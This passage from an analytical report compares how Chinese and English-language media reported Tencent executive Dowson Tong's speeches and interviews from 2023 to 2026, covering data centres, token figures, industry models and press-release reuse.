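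Three years later, he told the October 2026 summit that Tencent had opened or enlarged data centres in Frankfurt, Malaysia, Mexico, Osaka, Riyadh and Thailand within a year, and would expand further in Asia, the Middle East, Europe and the Americas. Beijing News' *腾讯汤道生* (2026) also quoted him as saying that the company had more than two million servers worldwide and that overseas demand for its AI had grown by a triple-digit percentage. Demand therefore at least doubled, but he gave neither a starting point nor a unit. The figure could refer to revenue, customers or tokens, and a doubling in tokens would be rather modest after the 5,000-fold rise in China's token use. Growth in overseas demand is plausible, since Tencent had reported in September 2025 that its number of overseas cloud clients had doubled in a year.

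All of this, including the new data centre in Riyadh, is cooperation between a supplier and its customers. It does not settle the questions involved in cooperation between states on AI rules, such as which tests a model must pass, who has to report an accident and what no country should build.

WAIC 2026 was largely about cooperation of that second kind. The evening before it opened, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. In his keynote the next day, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control at all times and promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

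Xi said that AI should be a "trustworthy" (*kexin*) tool and must be "controllable" (*kekong*), and Tencent uses the same two Chinese words for its agents. Tencent means that a company can stop its software from accessing the wrong file, while Xi was talking about humanity's control over the technology as a whole. Both words are stock terms in Chinese policy, so their use at Tong's summit is weak evidence that he has a view on the larger issue.

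Business and diplomacy can still involve the same countries. China signed a memorandum on AI cooperation with Thailand in 2025, and Thailand is on Tong's list of data centre locations for 2026. Neither account links the memorandum to the data centre plans.

### His job or his priorities?

The simplest explanation for Tong's emphasis is that his job has him speaking mostly to customers, who he says keep asking about security. Wang made many of the same points at the same event, which suggests that Tong was presenting the company's sales message as much as his own opinions.

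The other reading is that he talks about company data because he considers it the most important safety problem. His remarks about the trouble with AI-written code support this, since he raised the subject when the question was about other industries and it was hardly flattering to Tencent. His August essay for Tencent's internal magazine also supports it, since it was not addressed to customers. The parts of the essay that newspapers reported concern competition, products and who is accountable for an agent's work.

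But Tong's silence on severe risks is weak evidence about his priorities, because it may reflect the audiences he was addressing. In June, at Tencent's conference for business customers, he asked Yao what mattered most in the second half of AI. Yao said it was to build a lasting organisation in China for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. In Banyuetan's transcript, the rest of his answer covered resources, good products and exploratory research, but not safety. Tong replied that customers also praised Tencent's pragmatism, and moved on to how models and products fit together. Five months later, Yao warned an audience of scientists about pandemics. He may have changed his mind, but the change of audience explains the difference at least as well.

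His job probably explains most of what he says and may explain most of what he leaves out. His speeches can show what he thinks will persuade customers, but not what worries him in private. Decisions against Tencent's commercial interests would be more informative, such as holding back a WorkBuddy release because the testers weren't satisfied or turning down a contract because the customer's plans were dangerous, but no such case has turned up.

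## How did Chinese and international media report the speeches?

On 7 July 2023, the day after WAIC opened, Wenhui Bao printed two versions of Tong's main claim on the same page. Xu Jinghui reported him as saying that models can solve 70 to 80 percent of problems in 100 scenarios. Zhang Yi reported him as saying that models that look all-powerful often solve only 80 percent of an industry's problems, and that the other 20 percent easily go wrong and cause confusion. Tencent's English text, posted six days later, reads "up to 80 percent of problems across various scenarios".

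"Up to 80 percent" sets only an upper limit, so a model that solved 40 percent would also fit. Xu's version adds a lower limit and is more favorable to general models. Zhang's version gives the strongest reason to buy something else, because the failures do damage instead of just leaving a need unmet.

Tencent's text also omits the "100 scenarios", which hides an ambiguity. Tong could have meant that a general model gets three quarters of the questions right in each of 100 kinds of work, which would be a problem for every company, or that it handles 75 kinds perfectly and fails at the other 25, in which case most companies wouldn't need an industry model. Xu's quotation suggests the first meaning, because it adds that a model may fall short in any given scenario. Her version is probably the best evidence of his words, since it is a direct quotation from the next morning's paper, while Tencent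 edited its text and mixed in earlier comments.

Tong's advice to companies is also firmer in Tencent's English text, which says they "should" build an exclusive model on an industry model. In Xu's report, Tong says this is "perhaps" the better option.

Xu used Tong's remark to introduce a story about industry models, then turned to other companies' products, including a finance model from Transwarp. Zhang divided the industry into those who thought ChatGPT had opened a path to general AI and those who thought AI's value lay in specific uses. Tong's message was fairly conventional for that conference, since most speakers, including him, belonged to the second group, and Baidu's chief technology officer described a similar business.

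Zhang's article also has a passage on how to govern AI, which cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun wanted to build guardrails into AI and test them first on systems about as clever as a rat. Microsoft's head of Greater China listed six principles for responsible AI. The passage does not mention Tong, although Zhang quoted him elsewhere in the article. Tong may have said nothing on the subject that Zhang could use, which would fit Tencent's published text.

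No independent English report of the keynote has turned up. *From Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent to SenseTime, Chinese Tech Giants Fuels AI Race* (Li, 2023) covered Tencent that week because the company had updated its cloud service for models. Lv had already reported the industry-model strategy in English on 20 June, the day after Tencent launched its model store. Readers abroad could therefore learn of Tong's argument through news about Tencent's products.

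### Growth advice and "internal competition"

Huanqiu published both a summary and the full text of Tong's speech at the September 2024 summit. The 5 September headline was about three ways for companies to grow: becoming more efficient with digital tools, following new industrial trends and expanding abroad. Tong's warning that large models would not transform an ordinary company quickly appears further down.

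The summary quotes that warning without Tong's hedges. In the speech, he said that such hopes "seem" unrealistic and that cutting costs in existing work "should be" the more dependable path. The summary also leaves out his remark that companies had expected too much and lacked patience. It adds that Tencent's Hunyuan Turbo had just come first among Chinese models in a ranking by the testing organisation SuperCLUE. That ranking is not in the printed speech, where Tong instead said that the industry's attention was moving from models to their uses.

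Zhitong covered his interview two days later, writing in its English headline that large models should avoid "internal competition". Tong meant *neijuan*, or wasteful competition, though an English reader could easily take the phrase to mean rivalry between teams inside Tencent. In the interview he applied the term to model makers. In the keynote he had applied it to his customers' price wars and welcomed competition among model makers because it made models cheap, so neither the keynote report nor the interview report gave his full view.

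Zhitong's translated item is the only account of the interview found so far, so its exact wording is weak evidence. Another English item, China Business Forum's *Tencent Global Summit Unveils AI and Cloud Innovations for Enterprise Growth*, opened with companies' search for growth and Tencent's new products.

### Press releases after Davos

Several English pages covered Tong's appearance at Davos on 22 January 2026, but most of their content came from one press release (Tencent Cloud, 2026). The Australian news agency AAP carried the release on its website with a notice that AAP had no part in creating it. TechIntelPro's *Tencent Cloud CEO at Davos* (2026) condensed the same material into bullet points that day.

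TMTPost's *Tencent Executive Says AI Development Should Go Beyond AGI* (2026) went further, turning Tong's explanation of why customers want a choice of models into much broader advice about what AI developers should aim for. In the release, he contrasted the many types of model with the one big system that people call AGI (artificial general intelligence). The article also quoted him as saying "No one should be left behind", which is not in the release, so TMTPost must have had another source.

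The release includes one remark missing from the shorter versions, in which Tong encouraged young people to be curious and use free AI tools. It names Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao as one way to learn. Tong does not mention any risks of young people using chatbots in this text.

Coverage of Tencent's other events followed the same pattern. A broker's website ran the PR Newswire copy of Tencent's release on its September 2025 summit. In December, the entertainment site LionhearTV published the same material as *Tencent Global Digital Ecosystem Summit 2025 Launches Scenario-Based AI Capabilities* (2025), labeled "Press Release". For its 2026 cloud event in Hong Kong, Tencent supplied a two-sentence quotation from Tong, and FutureCIO (2026) repeated the second sentence word for word.

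The three web pages about the 2025 summit carry the same Tencent press release, so they amount to one report. The release is good evidence of what Tencent wanted people to hear from Tong, but nobody questions him in it, and republishing it doesn't make its claims more reliable.

### Two men on stage, one in the headlines

English-language coverage of Tencent's conference on 5 June 2026 focused on Yao Shunyu rather than Tong. Deng's article in the South China Morning Post quoted only Yao and mentioned Tong in a photo caption. Zheng and Liao's article, *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*, also took its headline from Yao. It covered Tong in the last paragraph, on how AI now writes most of Tencent's code.

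Jiemian's Chinese-language report, *汤道生对话姚顺雨* (2026), named both men in the headline, with Tong first. It differed most from the two English reports in whose response it gave to the criticism that Tencent had been slow. The English reports gave Yao's response, that AI is a long-term game, while Jiemian gave Tong's, that AI is a marathon of ten years or more and not a 100-metre sprint. Both men made the point, so neither account is wrong, but readers of the English reports would not know that Tong had defended the company.

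The English editors had decent reasons to focus on Yao. Sinica described Tong as the host, and Yao remarked that Tong had asked him a lot of questions, then asked one in return. Yao was also more newsworthy, as a 28-year-old former OpenAI researcher whose move to Tencent had drawn attention. But the format doesn't fully explain the coverage, since Tong talked at some length about how AI had changed product development, and the English versions left most of that out.

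Other coverage of the conference did not cover the conversation. Tencent's English release promoted its suite of AI tools for work. TMTPost's *Tencent Launches Buddy AI Program to Open Developer Tools for Corporate Agents* reported on a partner programme with 23 founding members, including Ping An Bank and Trip.com.

The two long versions of the conversation also differ. In Sinica's, Tong asks about the cost of tokens and observes that models sometimes pursue dead ends. Jiemian's shorter text keeps the question but omits the observation, which was the most concrete part of the question. When Yao recalls the future work he listed in his doctoral thesis, Sinica has "safe and robust deployment" and Jiemian has only "robust deployment". Either Jiemian cut "safe" or Google's Gemini, which translated the conversation for Sinica, added it.

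The word "alignment" in the translation could mislead readers looking for Tong's views on safety. Tong says that "the challenge of alignment" struck him deeply, but he was talking about getting product teams and model builders to agree on what they want, which is mainly a management problem. In AI safety, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

### Short items and long interviews

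Eastmoney's headline about the October 2026 keynote began with Tencent and Tong's name and ended by saying that average daily token use had passed 500 trillion. The figure was for China, which the article stated in its first sentence but the headline omitted. Eastmoney had reposted the item, with its original headline, from a financial newswire, and its page included a chart of Tencent's share price.

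An investor who read only the headline could well have mistakenly credited Tencent with the whole country's consumption. That reading is plausible because Tencent's WorkBuddy alone was using more than 100 trillion tokens a day by early November.

Shenzhen TV's *不再是低成本而是AI生产力* (2026) covered Tong's remarks in a single sentence and a video clip. According to the headline, China's new advantage in technology is "no longer low cost but AI productivity". The sentence underneath makes a milder claim, that the advantage is not low cost but "more" the efficiency that AI brings.

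In the interview that Jiemian published the next day, though, Tong emphasized low cost. Responding to people overseas who think AI will never be profitable, he said that a company using expensive models and inefficient computing needs a huge amount of new revenue to break even, while China's open-source models are making AI cheaper and so lowering that amount. This is compatible with the Shenzhen TV clip, since cheap models may be what makes the efficiency affordable, but it is a fuller argument that viewers could not have inferred from the clip.

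The longer interviews are more independent than the news items because journalists chose the questions. But Jiemian and Caijing both drew on the same press session, and their introductions share almost identical sentences, including the one about WorkBuddy's reach among China's largest companies. Those sentences most likely came from a Tencent press handout, so a figure that appears in both outlets should not be counted as confirmed twice.

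Caijing arranged Tong's answers by theme, under a headline about giving experimental projects a clear "North Star". Jiemian printed the questions with his answers, which shows where journalists pressed him. One asked whether customers could take their agents elsewhere, and another asked whether spending on WorkBuddy had any limit. "Our capital is also limited," Tong replied, while calling the product strategically important. Caijing's article omits both exchanges but includes his admission that token use is not a rigorous measure of value, which is missing from the Eastmoney item.

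### What reached readers abroad

The clearest example of a journalist getting new comments from Tong for an international audience dates from around the September 2023 summit. In a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW, a Texas television station, he answered a question about American restrictions on technology exports. "The constraint that we're facing will hinder the progress," he said, adding that Chinese demand for computing power far exceeded supply. He said companies were responding by focusing on specific uses and "building models of the appropriate size".

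Tencent's edited keynote presents smaller industry models simply as the better choice for customers. Tong also described them to CNBC as a way of coping with a shortage of chips. Both can be true, but only the shortage would give a company reason to reconsider smaller models once chips became plentiful.

Other English reports from that week focused more on business. Bangkok Post's *Tencent focuses on AI to drive cloud services* (2023) reported his view that demand from companies training their own models would drive growth in cloud computing. Cheng's *Tencent unveils large language model* (2023), published in China Daily, an English-language Chinese newspaper, quoted him on the size of Hunyuan.

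In this small sample, English-language reports of the speeches covered products, competition, chips and customers' choice of models. Two English searches for reports of the October 2026 keynote found none. Searches may have missed some coverage, partly because English-language outlets use two names for him. The South China Morning Post calls him Dowson Tong, while Yicai calls him Tang Daosheng.

None of the independent English-language coverage found for this report quotes Tong on AI regulation or severe risks. Chinese reports gave some coverage to the security of company data. Caijing's account of the October keynote covered it in the final paragraph, after the products, while Jiemian mentioned in its introduction that customers wanted a secure environment.

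Journalists also missed chances to raise the subject. Yangtse Evening Post's *这场全球数字生态大会，秀出了哪些AI”肌肉”？* (2026) described how L'Oréal's beauty advisers, each with more than 2,000 customers on WeCom, use AI to search chat records for potential buyers. The newspaper presented this as a relief for the advisers and did not ask whether customers had agreed to the searches. In the Jiemian interview, Tong himself brought up security when asked how to tell whether AI was bringing benefits.
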